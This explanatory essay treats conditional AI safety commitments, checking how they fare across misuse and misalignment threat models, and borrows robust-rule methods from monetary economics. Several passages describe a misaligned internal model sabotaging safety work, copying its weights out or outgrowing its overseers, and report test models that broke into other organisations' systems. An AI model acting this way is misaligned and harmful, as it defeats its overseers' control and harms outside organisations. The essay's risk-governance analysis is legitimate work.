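# Designing conditional AI safety commitments that hold up under competing threat models

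## What is a conditional safety commitment, and why test it against rival views?

A conditional safety commitment, also called an if-then commitment, is a promise or legal duty of the form "if this happens, then that must follow". In AI, the "if" usually concerns what a model can do. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer must have specified protections in place, and must hold the model back until they are. Most such commitments are voluntary and appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies describe how they plan to handle severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the practice into law.

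In a conditional safety commitment, the "if" part is the trigger, a condition someone can measure or judge, and the "then" part is the response, which may be a protection, a restriction or a delay. Someone also has to judge whether the trigger has been met, and the parties have to agree in advance what happens if it is met before the response is ready. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* addressed these issues in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted developers to name the observations that would indicate it was unsafe to continue, the protections they would need by then, and the tests that would give early warning. It also wanted them to be prepared to pause, and to let outsiders check their work.

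### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, went through one commitment in detail in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. It addresses the danger that a future model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, and few of those want to. Anyone with access to such a model could get that expertise from it.

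The trigger is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone who probably has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field. He suggests that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent.

The response requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop even a determined user from getting the advice out of it. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The first requirement does little good without the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both should not deploy the model or even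 store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. This promise is hard to keep. The updated text of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached the trigger would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen or, far more easily, quiz the model on biology. A model that does badly on the quiz is probably far from the trigger, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper therefore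 suggests a buffer, so that the response starts when tests show that the ability is near, before it is clearly present. In 2024, companies mostly judged for themselves whether the trigger had been reached, with some plans to involve boards and outside auditors. Karnofsky thought that conditional commitments would need qualified external auditors, backed by regulation, to succeed in the long run.

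At the time, even the best models seemed well short of this trigger. But Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

### Why people who disagree can sign the same promise

Karnofsky favors the conditional form mainly because people disagree about when, or whether, the dangerous ability will arrive. People who think it is about to arrive will expect the commitment to bring in strong protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than some testing, so neither group has to persuade the other. METR made the same argument about people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry, but added that the tests must be accurate enough.

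Suppose testing costs *T*, and the response, if triggered, costs *C* and averts harm worth *H*. A person who puts probability *p* on the trigger going off expects a net gain of *p*(*H* − *C*) − *T* from the commitment. A doubter, with *p* close to zero, expects to lose about *T*, while a believer, with *p* close to one, expects to gain nearly *H* − *C*. If both accept that *H* is larger than *C* once the trigger has gone off, and *T* is small, their disagreement over *p* hardly matters.

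The same reasoning explains why conditional commitments suit expensive protections. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that developers can take quick and cheap measures now if those would remove a risk.

But people with different views of AI risk disagree not only about *p* but also about the trigger and which response would work, and the arithmetic depends on agreement about both the trigger and the response.

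### What the form leaves unsettled

To write a commitment, the parties must choose which danger to watch for. That choice depends on a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause severe harm. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sorts threat models by the origin of the harm, since the origin determines which interventions are appropriate. Karnofsky's first requirement for any trigger is a plausible threat model, and he sketches six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last concerns the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The first five mainly concern what people might do with a model, so even this fairly broad list leans towards one kind of danger.

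Company lists can be narrower. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* also observes that companies had published their triggers with little explanation of how they chose them. One developer did explain its choice. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it says it concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks". Even if the company follows that framework faithfully, it offers little to anyone whose main worry is a risk the company considers theoretical.

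The parties also need to agree on how much warning they will get. A buffer helps only if it covers the time until the next round of tests plus the time needed to prepare the response. A modest buffer is enough if abilities grow slowly, but if they jump, a developer could go from a reassuring result to a model well past the trigger with no test in between. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that safety tests depend on assumptions about threat models, about how well easier tasks stand in for the dangerous one, and about models that do not exist yet, and that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. Karnofsky himself cautions in the Carnegie Endowment paper that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that the commitments would be mature enough to contain them.

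The harm could come from members of the public after the model is released, or it could start inside the company that built it, and a response that applies in one place may be missing in the other.

### Misuse, misalignment and takeoff

Much of the disagreement on these points stems from two older disputes over what the main danger is and how fast AI progresses.

Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm. The system does what its user asks, and the problem is the user. Karnofsky's weapons adviser is an example, as are AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues classify all of these as malicious use.

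Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. In the most serious version, people lose control of the system completely. Researchers differ considerably on how likely this is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as a grave danger on the default path, because it expects AI systems to far surpass human experts while scientists understand very little about the goals these systems develop in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring.

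In a slow takeoff, AI takes years to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Several generations of models would come out along the way, so developers could watch each one in use and correct their tests and safeguards before the next.

In a fast takeoff, the same climb takes months or even minutes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that people who had not already solved the problem of control would then have very little time to do so, though it allows that such speed may be impossible. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is AI that speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take about a year and a half at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is much closer to a fast takeoff than a slow one, and Gan (2026) builds a model on this figure in *Risk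 Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Combining the two disputes gives four worlds:

| | Misuse is the main danger | Misalignment is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Abilities that help attackers grow over years, and developers can improve their safeguards between releases. | Weaker models show unintended behaviour first, so researchers have years to study it. |
| **Fast takeoff** | A model goes from harmless to very useful for attackers within months, perhaps between two rounds of tests. | A model that does AI research inside a company outgrows its overseers within months, perhaps before the public has seen it. |

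Many people worry about both misalignment and misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) take both dangers to be severe. They also give a reason to doubt that developers can protect against every threat at once just by adding more safeguards. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. They think some approaches to alignment could avoid this problem. Karnofsky, however, notes that many threat models call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights.

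### One commitment in two worlds

Suppose a company promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities before public release, and to withhold the model if its safeguards fall short. This promise is sensible if the danger is misuse by members of the public and abilities grow slowly, because the check happens before those people can access the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that such checks can prevent many harms of this kind.

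Now suppose the danger is a misaligned model that the company already uses for its own research. The model could sabotage safety work or copy its weights to outside machines weeks or months before anyone runs the release check, so the check would not prevent this. Nor would it stop some kinds of misuse, such as by an employee or by a thief who takes the weights before release. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest.

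Amazon's response to a dangerous capability, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues, bars only public deployment. But developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and research, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run these internal models with fewer safety constraints than the ones they sell, but notes that this is speculative because outsiders see so little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules cover internal use incompletely, partly because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is vague. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and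 hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a model in the OpenAI case as unreleased.

### The economists' question

Monetary economists have dealt with a similar problem, because central banks must set interest rates even though economists disagree about how the economy works. Some researchers therefore began looking for a rule that does acceptably well in every model they take seriously, rather than trying to determine which model is right. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) continues this work, comparing interest-rate paths by how badly each could turn out.

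This method and the AI commitments come from separate literatures. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored several conditional AI commitments in all four worlds and compared the results. Climate researchers have done something similar. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) scores 100 candidate policies in 100 versions of the world. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each version, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which covers risky technology in general, takes a worst-case approach to uncertainty about how developers learn of the dangers, and arrives at a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

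The closest work on AI is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026). In its model, a regulator divides a lab's computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research before anyone knows how well safety research works. The regulator picks the fixed division whose worst shortfall across 13 versions of the safety technology is smallest. In the ten versions where safety research does not also make models more capable, the catastrophe probability under this rule is within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same options. But the model includes only one lab and one danger, loss of control through misalignment, and the rule has no trigger.

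Gan's other paper does include a rule with a trigger. If the assessed monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling, the lab slows down and moves computing power into safety research. Across the ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tests, the rule's effect ranges from lowering the probability of catastrophe by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research from the start, with no trigger, lowers the probability in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 points. These figures come from a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not a forecast, and they don't cover misuse.

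## How do monetary economists test one rule against several models?

A central bank tries to keep inflation low and steady without causing recessions, and its main tool is a short-term interest rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises this rate, other borrowing gets more expensive, people and firms spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly. A monetary policy rule is a formula for how far to move the rate as the economy changes.

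### The Taylor rule

The best-known formula is the one that Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, offered as a representative example:

*i* = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y* + 2

Here *i* is the federal funds rate in percent, and π is inflation, the percentage by which prices rose over the previous four quarters. The output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which total output is above or below its trend. The 2 in the brackets is the inflation target in percent. The 2 at the end is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that suits an economy with inflation on target and output on trend.

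If inflation is 2 percent and output is on trend, the rule gives a rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent and output to 1 percent above trend, the rule gives 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 7.5 percent. In a recession with inflation at 1 percent and output 3 percent below trend, it gives 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1 percent.

Each extra point of inflation therefore adds 1.5 points to the interest rate. If the central bank added only half a point, the cost of borrowing after inflation would fall, and people would spend more just when the bank wanted them to spend less. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) describes this more than one-for-one response as a key feature of the rule.

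Taylor did not expect central banks to follow the formula mechanically. After the stock market crash of October 1987, the Federal Reserve supplied banks with extra reserves, a response that no simple rule could have guided. The formula tracked actual policy closely from 1987 to 1992, but Nakamura and colleagues find that it fits poorly in the early 1980s and in most of the period since the early 2000s. In early 2022 the actual rate was more than 11 percentage points below the one the formula gives. The formula also depends on good estimates of the output gap. From 1966 to 1979, officials were too optimistic about how much the economy could produce. With the estimates they had at the time, the formula matches their policy well, although economists widely regard that policy as a serious failure.

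### Why the best coefficients differ between models

The coefficients of 0.5 are round numbers that Taylor chose for ease of discussion. To find better ones, economists use models, which are sets of equations for how inflation, output and interest rates affect one another. They add random shocks, such as a jump in costs, to a model and see how steady the economy stays under a given rule. In a comparison of nine such models that Taylor describes, rules that responded to prices and output did better than rules that responded to the exchange rate or the money supply, but the results did not agree on how strong the response should be.

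Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, show where such differences come from. They take three models of the US economy, none of which is a special case of another, and use a rule that also takes account of the previous quarter's interest rate, *i*₋₁:

*i* = ρ*i*₋₁ + (1 − ρ)π + απ + β*y*

This version leaves out the constants, which don't affect how steady the economy is. The coefficient ρ sets how much of the previous interest rate carries over into the new one, α sets the extra response to inflation, and β sets the response to the output gap. In Taylor's rule, ρ is 0 and α and β are both 0.5.

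In the first model, firms set prices according to the inflation they expect, and spending depends on expected future interest rates. If people expect a small rise in the central bank's rate to be followed by larger ones, long-term rates go up at once and spending falls. Small, persistent moves therefore have a large effect, so the best value of ρ is about 1.5, which means each rise builds on the last.

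The second model is backward-looking. Inflation depends on past inflation, output depends on past output, and expected future policy has no effect. A change in the interest rate takes several years to have its full effect. With ρ at 1.5, the central bank would keep raising the rate long after it should have reversed course, and the economy would swing further and further from its target. The best value of ρ in this model is close to zero.

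The third model mixes the two. People look ahead, but habits make their spending slow to change, inflation depends partly on past inflation, and some households spend whatever they earn. Its best ρ is about 0.9.

All three models are meant to be plausible accounts of the same economy, with numbers estimated from US data or chosen to match them. Levin and Williams suggest imagining a policy committee in which each member believes in a different model, an idea they credit to Patrick Minford. A robust rule may be nobody's favorite, but every member can accept how it performs in their own model.

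### Writing down the loss

To compare rules, the committee needs a measure of how badly each one does. Levin and Williams use a standard loss function:

*L* = Var(π) + λVar(*y*) + φVar(Δ*i*)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, so a two-point deviation counts four times as much as a one-point deviation. Δ*i* is the change in the interest rate from one quarter to the next. The weights λ and φ measure how much the policymaker dislikes swings in output and in the interest rate, relative to swings in inflation.

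Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5. Under the best possible policy in the backward-looking model, the variance is 5.1 for inflation, 4.8 for output and 2.8 for interest-rate changes. The loss is 5.1 + 4.8 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 11.3.

Economists disagree about the weights as well as the models. Some think a central bank should care only about inflation, which makes λ zero. Others have tried to derive λ from the welfare of households and got about 0.01 or about 1, depending on how long they assume firms keep their prices fixed. Levin and Williams therefore repeat the test for twelve combinations of λ and φ. Within each combination, all the committee members share the same weights, so the method is for people who share goals but disagree about how the economy works. People with different goals must first agree on them or run the test separately for each set of goals.

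Some economists measure welfare directly instead. In *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025) calculate how well off households are under each rule. They express the difference between two rules as the share of consumption households would give up to have the better one, which makes losses in different models directly comparable.

### Testing every rule in every model

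Next, a computer searches for the values of ρ, α and β that give the lowest loss in each model separately. A policy that responded to every variable in the model would do slightly better, but a rule with many coefficients can fit one model's peculiarities and then do badly in the others. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) traces this observation to a 1999 comparison of four US models. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland therefore look for a simple rule that comes close to the best policy in each model and performs well across all of them.

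The economist then puts each rule into the models it was not designed for and records the loss. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, Levin and Williams get these losses:

| Rule (ρ, α, β) | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule for the forward-looking model (1.5, 1.5, 2.5) | 10.0 | 28.8 | Unstable |
| Best simple rule for the mixed model (0.9, 0.5, 0.8) | 12.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 |
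| Best simple rule for the backward-looking model (0.1, 1.5, 1.5) | 14.4 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Best possible policy in each model | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 |

"Unstable" means that the swings grow without limit, so the loss is infinite. The bottom row is a benchmark rather than a single rule, because the best possible policy differs in each column.

The raw losses are hard to interpret, so Levin and Williams also report the percentage by which each loss exceeds the benchmark. For comparison, they calculate that the loss in the US economy was about 125 percent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They would call a rule satisfactory if its loss were within 25 or even 50 percent of the benchmark, and unacceptable if its loss were much more than 100 percent above it. The second rule in the table has a loss 10 percent above the benchmark in its own model and 581 percent above it in the backward-looking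 model.

### Choosing a rule

Once the losses are known, someone has to decide how to combine them. Write *L*ₘ(*r*) for the loss from rule *r* in model *m*.

The Bayesian criterion gives each model a weight *w*ₘ, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the rule with the lowest weighted average loss:

choose *r* to minimize Σₘ *w*ₘ*L*ₘ(*r*)

Taking a weighted average across models assumes that the policymaker can say how much each model should count, and that a good result in one model can make up for a bad result in another, in proportion to the weights. Averaging still rules out any policy that is unstable in a model with a positive weight, however small, because the average loss is then infinite.

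Minimax looks only at the worst result:

choose *r* to minimize maxₘ *L*ₘ(*r*)

Judging a rule by its worst result across the models requires no weights, which is useful when nobody can agree on them. But this method treats every model on the list as worth guarding against, so adding one far-fetched model can change which rule is chosen. It also assumes that a loss of a given size means the same thing in every model.

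Minimax regret first subtracts the loss that was unavoidable. If *B*ₘ is the loss under the best available policy in model *m*, the criterion is:

choose *r* to minimize maxₘ [*L*ₘ(*r*) − *B*ₘ]

The quantity in the brackets is the regret, which is what the policymaker loses by not having known that model *m* was right. This criterion needs no weights either, but it requires knowing the best achievable result in each model. The ranking of rules can also depend on which policies count as available. If someone discovers a better policy for one model, every other rule's regret in that model goes up, and two existing rules can switch places in the ranking.

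Levin and Williams searched for the best rule under equal weights and the best rule under minimax. Adding these two to the rules above gives the following comparison, with regret calculated from their losses:

| Rule | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forward-looking model | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Best for the mixed model | 36.9 | 77.3 | 66.0 |
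| Best for the backward-looking model | 17.2 | 25.8 | 6.3 |
| Lowest average loss (0.6, 0.8, 1.1) | 15.8 | 22.5 | 3.0 |
| Minimax (0.9, 0.5, 0.8) | 18.4 | 21.5 | 10.2 |

The minimax rule has the smallest worst loss by definition, but it does much worse on regret than the rule with the lowest average loss. This is because the mixed model has large swings under any policy, and no rule can get its loss below 19.5. Minimizing the worst loss therefore means keeping the loss low in that model while letting the loss in the backward-looking model rise from a possible 11.3 until both are 21.5. Levin and Williams consider this sensitivity to the lowest loss possible in each model a problem with minimax, and using regret removes it.

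The same difficulty arises in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, a study of interest-rate paths. A large part of the loss is the same whatever path the central bank chooses, and that part mostly determines which version of the economy counts as the worst. The two paths the paper compares have nearly the same worst-case loss (101.0 and 103.8), but their worst-case regret, which cancels the common part, differs widely (26.5 and 49.5). Using regret also changes the recommended path, with rates rising much more strongly towards the end.

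Regret can be measured in points or as a percentage, and the choice can change which model a rule appears to do worse in. The rule with the lowest average loss has a regret of 3.0 points in the mixed model and 2.5 points in the forward-looking one. In percentage terms, its regret is 15 percent in the mixed model and 26 percent in the forward-looking one, because the forward-looking model has a smaller loss to begin with. Whoever runs the test should decide in advance which measure better reflects what people care about.

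### Fault tolerance

To explain why a compromise works or fails, which a single score doesn't show, Levin and Williams borrow the idea of fault tolerance from engineering. A fault-tolerant system keeps working when something in it goes wrong.

Economists measure a model's fault tolerance by taking the best rule for that model, changing one coefficient while keeping the others fixed, and plotting the loss against that coefficient. If the curve is shallow around its minimum, the model is fault tolerant, since a policymaker can miss the best setting by a wide margin with little extra loss, whereas a narrow V means that even a small departure raises the loss sharply. In the backward-looking model, the curve for ρ is fairly flat up to about 0.75 and then climbs steeply.

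Putting the curves for two models on one graph shows whether a compromise exists. If both curves are shallow, almost any setting between their lowest points will do, even when those points are far apart. If one is shallow and the other steep, the robust setting lies close to the steep curve's lowest point. If both are steep and their lowest points are far apart, every setting performs badly in at least one model. In the extreme case, the models' stable ranges don't overlap, so every setting is disastrous in at least one of them.

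Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve is roughly a parabola, so the regret from a setting θ is about *a*(θ − θ_A)² in model A and *b*(θ − θ_B)² in model B, where θ_A and θ_B are the best settings and *a* and *b* measure how steep the curves are. The minimax regret setting is the point between θ_A and θ_B where the two regrets are equal. It is halfway if the curves are equally steep, but a quarter of the way from A to B if A's curve is nine times as steep. Doubling the distance between the two best settings quadruples the smallest achievable worst regret.

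This shortcut changes one coefficient at a time, so it can miss cases where two changes are harmless separately but harmful together. Levin and Williams therefore use the curves to see where a compromise might lie and then run the full search over all three coefficients.

### Robust control

Another group of economists starts from one model and asks how wrong it could be. This approach, called robust control, also comes from engineering. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, write the problem like this:

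choose *K* to minimize the largest value of *R*(*K*, *M* + Δ) over all Δ in *D*

*K* is the policy rule, *M* is the base model, Δ is an unknown error in the model, *D* is the set of errors the policymaker wants to guard against, and *R* is the expected loss. This is a minimax problem in which every alternative model is a distortion of *M*. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who did much to bring the approach into economics, describing "an uncountable cloud of alternative models" around a single approximating model.

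If the cloud is too small, the rule protects against very little, and if it is too large, the rule guards against absurd possibilities. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) suggest setting the cloud's size with detection error probabilities, which are the chances that a statistician with the available data would mistake one model for the other. The cloud can leave out alternatives that the data would easily rule out.

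Onatski and Stock give two reasons for preferring this to a Bayesian average. A realistic model has many uncertain parameters, and no policymaker can give sensible probabilities for all of them. The policymaker may also fear a breakdown from a source nobody has identified, and so can't assign it a probability.

They apply the method to the same backward-looking model that Levin and Williams later used, with a rule that has only two coefficients, one for inflation and one for the output gap. Taylor's values are 1.5 and 0.5. If the model is exactly right, the best values are 2.71 and 1.58. One robust version raises them to 6.42 and 2.75, because the worst case is an unstable economy in which interest rates have almost no effect, and only a very strong response can control it. Earlier work had usually found that uncertainty justifies caution.

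That result depends on what goes into *D*. The values 6.42 and 2.75 come from guarding against both bad luck and errors in the model. When Onatski and Stock guard only against model errors, and make those errors as large as any rule can withstand, the values fall to 3.2 and 2.3. Onatski and Williams (2003) warn in *Modeling Model Uncertainty* that different assumptions about the uncertainty can lead to drastically different "robust" policies.

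Levin and Williams used several models because errors around a single model still act through that model's structure. Small distortions cannot turn a backward-looking economy into one where people plan ahead, and a rule that is robust around one model can fail badly in the other. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) combines the use of several models with allowance for errors around each. The policymaker lists several models with some scientific basis but fears that none is correct, so the rule has to cope with both the disagreement between the models and the errors in each.

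### Where the weights come from

The Bayesian criterion needs a weight for each model. The simplest choice is to weight every model equally, as Levin and Williams do in their main results. The alternative is to base the weights on data.

Monetary economists have traditionally used Bayesian model averaging. Each model starts with a prior weight, which is multiplied by the probability the model gave to the observed data. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* describes how Cogley and Sargent averaged over three models this way to explain why the Federal Reserve was slow to bring inflation down in the 1970s. A drawback of the method is that it assumes one of the models is true and is designed to identify it. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight tends to end up on a single model, even if that model is only slightly less wrong than the others.

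Deák and colleagues use prediction pools instead, a technique they take from Geweke and Amisano. A pool mixes the models' forecasts and chooses the mixture that would have predicted best:

choose the weights *w*ₘ to maximize Σₜ log[Σₘ *w*ₘ*p*ₘ(*t*)]

Here *p*ₘ(*t*) is the probability that model *m*, using only earlier data, assigned to what happened at time *t*. The formula doesn't require any model to be true. A model can gain weight by being right when the others are wrong.

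A made-up example shows the difference. Eight of ten quarters are calm and two are in a crisis. Model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 in each calm quarter and 0.1 in each crisis quarter. Model B gives it 0.3 and 0.6. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian averaging multiplies these probabilities and puts about 99 percent of the weight on A. The best pool puts 84 percent on A and 16 percent on B, because B predicts crisis quarters better. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, Bayesian averaging drops B almost completely, while the pool's weights stay the same.

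Deák and colleagues applied this to three models of the US economy. The first has no obstacles to lending, the second has them between households and banks, and the third has them between banks and the firms that borrow. They re-estimated each model on a growing stretch of data and scored its forecasts of seven economic variables up to two years ahead. The pool gave the three models weights of about 63, 37 and 0 percent, while Bayesian averaging gave them about 1, 99 and 0 percent.

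They then found the rule with the highest weighted average of household welfare. Its worst regret across the three models was 0.014 percent of consumption, compared with 0.034 to 0.137 percent for the rules designed for a single model. The pool rule was not chosen to minimize regret, so its regret is a separate check on it.

In principle, the method works for quite different kinds of models, and outside economics too. According to Deák and colleagues, the models only need to share a policy instrument, produce probabilistic forecasts, and include some measure of welfare. In practice, scoring the forecasts also requires a long enough record of outcomes.

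The weights also depend on which forecasts count. The third model did noticeably better during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but its earlier record was so poor that its weight stayed at zero. When only the forecasts of inflation and output growth counted, the same model had the highest weight for most of the period.

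## What did those tests find about robust rules?

Levin and Williams ran their test for all twelve combinations of weights, and rules built for a single model usually did badly in the others. The best simple rule for the forward-looking model made the backward-looking economy unstable every time. The best one for the mixed model made it unstable in seven of the twelve cases and more than doubled the loss in the other five. The rule for the backward-looking model did better, with losses in the other two models 25 to 66 percent above the best possible as long as output had some weight.

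A compromise rule, the one with the lowest average loss across the models, did better still. When λ, the weight on swings in output, was 0.5 or more, its loss averaged 14 to 24 percent above the best possible and was never more than 35 percent above it in any one model. That is well inside the range Levin and Williams call satisfactory. They add that the rule would still be nearly optimal for a policymaker who trusted one model much more than the others.

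The compromise rule has only three coefficients, and adding three more barely improved it. Removing the previous quarter's interest rate from the rule mattered more. With λ at 1, removing it raised the average loss by 10 or 20 percent, depending on how much the policymaker disliked changes in the interest rate.

Levin and Williams also tested the compromise rules in five models they had not used to choose the rules. With some weight on output, losses were 3 to 68 percent above the lowest possible, which they called "reasonable (although not stellar)".

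### When only inflation counts

The compromise failed when the policymaker gave output no weight. The table shows, for each model, how far the rule with the lowest average loss fell short of the best possible policy when φ, the weight on interest-rate changes, was 0.5. Bracketed figures give the same shortfall in points, calculated from Levin and Williams's losses.

| Weight on output (λ) | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
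|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127% (2.4) | 61% (2.4) | 38% (2.0) |
| 0.5 | 20% (1.7) | 13% (2.0) | 10% (0.9) |
| 1 | 26% (2.5) | 15% (3.0) | 12% (1.4) |
| 2 | 34% (3.7) | 20% (5.0) | 15% (2.3) |

With λ at zero, the fault-tolerance curves show that the conflict between the three models is over β, the response to the output gap. The best β is near zero in the two models where people look ahead and about 0.9 in the backward-looking one, and the loss rises steeply on either side of the best value. All three models tolerate a wide range of values for α, the extra response to inflation, and any ρ between about 0.25 and 0.75.

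In the backward-looking model, the central bank can lower inflation only by first lowering output, so it has to respond to the output gap even if it cares only about inflation. In the other two models, policy also works through what people expect, and responding to inflation is enough to keep inflation steady. Responding to the gap as well would make output steadier, which a central bank that cares only about inflation doesn't value, and would make inflation and interest rates less steady.

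A wrong coefficient does less damage when the policymaker also cares about output, because its effects partly cancel out. For example, a central bank that responds too strongly to inflation makes output and interest rates less steady but inflation steadier. When a policymaker has only one goal, much less of the harm is offset.

Levin and Williams conclude that no simple rule is robust when only inflation counts (λ = 0). Their conclusion depends partly on measuring the shortfall in percent. In points, the shortfall is about the same at λ = 0 as at λ = 1, but it is much larger in percent because the best possible loss is much smaller. The compromise raises the standard deviation of inflation by about half a percentage point in each model, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much the policymaker minds it. The rules built for one model fail more clearly, since two of the three still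 make the backward-looking economy unstable.

### Rules that look too far ahead

Interest rate changes take time to work, so some central banks respond to forecast inflation rather than current inflation. If oil prices jump, a bank that uses forecasts can act before the increase spreads to other prices. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested rules of this kind in five models of the US economy. One is a small textbook model with two equations, and the other four are larger and estimated from US data. In all five, people's expectations are consistent with the model, but the models differ in how slowly the economy responds. In the four larger models, the effect of a surprise interest rate rise on inflation peaks after three to nine quarters, depending on the model.

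Forecasts helped very little. The best forecast horizon was never more than four quarters. Compared with the best rule that used only current data, the best forecast rule reduced the loss by at most 20 percent, and by no more than 5 percent in three of the models. Rules that responded to forecast inflation and ignored the output gap could be much worse. With λ at one third, they more than doubled the loss in two of the larger models and made it about eight times as large in the textbook model.

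Long forecast horizons caused a more basic problem. Under a well-designed rule, only one path for the economy is consistent with people's expectations. If inflation started anywhere else, it would move further and further from its target, so people can rule that out. But if the central bank responds strongly to the inflation it expects in four years, inflation may return to target by then wherever it starts. More than one path is then consistent with people's expectations, and inflation can jump today simply because people expect it to. Economists call this indeterminacy, and it exposes the economy to swings that aren't caused by changes in costs, demand or other real conditions.

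Levin and colleagues found that with a horizon of 16 quarters and no response to the output gap, nearly every combination of coefficients they tried led to indeterminacy in four of the five models. The exception was a model in which inflation changes so slowly that today's inflation still affects the forecast four years ahead. With a one-year horizon and a coefficient of 1 on the current output gap, almost every combination avoided indeterminacy in all five models.

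Levin and colleagues also checked ten rules that other researchers had proposed or estimated. Half came from analysts at central banks. Only two of the ten avoided indeterminacy in every model, and all five rules with a horizon of two years or more produced it in at least two models. They acknowledge that the problem might not arise if people learned from experience instead of forming the expectations these models assume.

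They end by proposing a benchmark rule:

*i* = *i*₋₁ + 0.4(π₊₄ − π\*) + 0.4*y*

Here π₊₄ is the inflation forecast for a year ahead and π\* is the inflation target. In all five models, the loss under this rule is within 20 percent of the loss under the best rule based on current data when λ is one third or 1, and within 48 percent when λ is 3. When λ is zero, the loss is 13 to 379 percent higher than under the best rule based on current data.

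But Levin and colleagues also found a rule based on current data that performs very well in all five models when the objective includes only inflation. So a narrow objective alone does not rule out robustness. Levin and Williams's test had a narrow objective, but its models also included a purely backward-looking economy.

The benchmark's good results also depend on which models are on the list. The rule carries the whole previous interest rate over into the new one, and Levin and Williams report that rules like this usually make the backward-looking model unstable. None of the five models here is purely backward-looking, so the benchmark was not tested on a model of that kind.

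### The cost of full insurance

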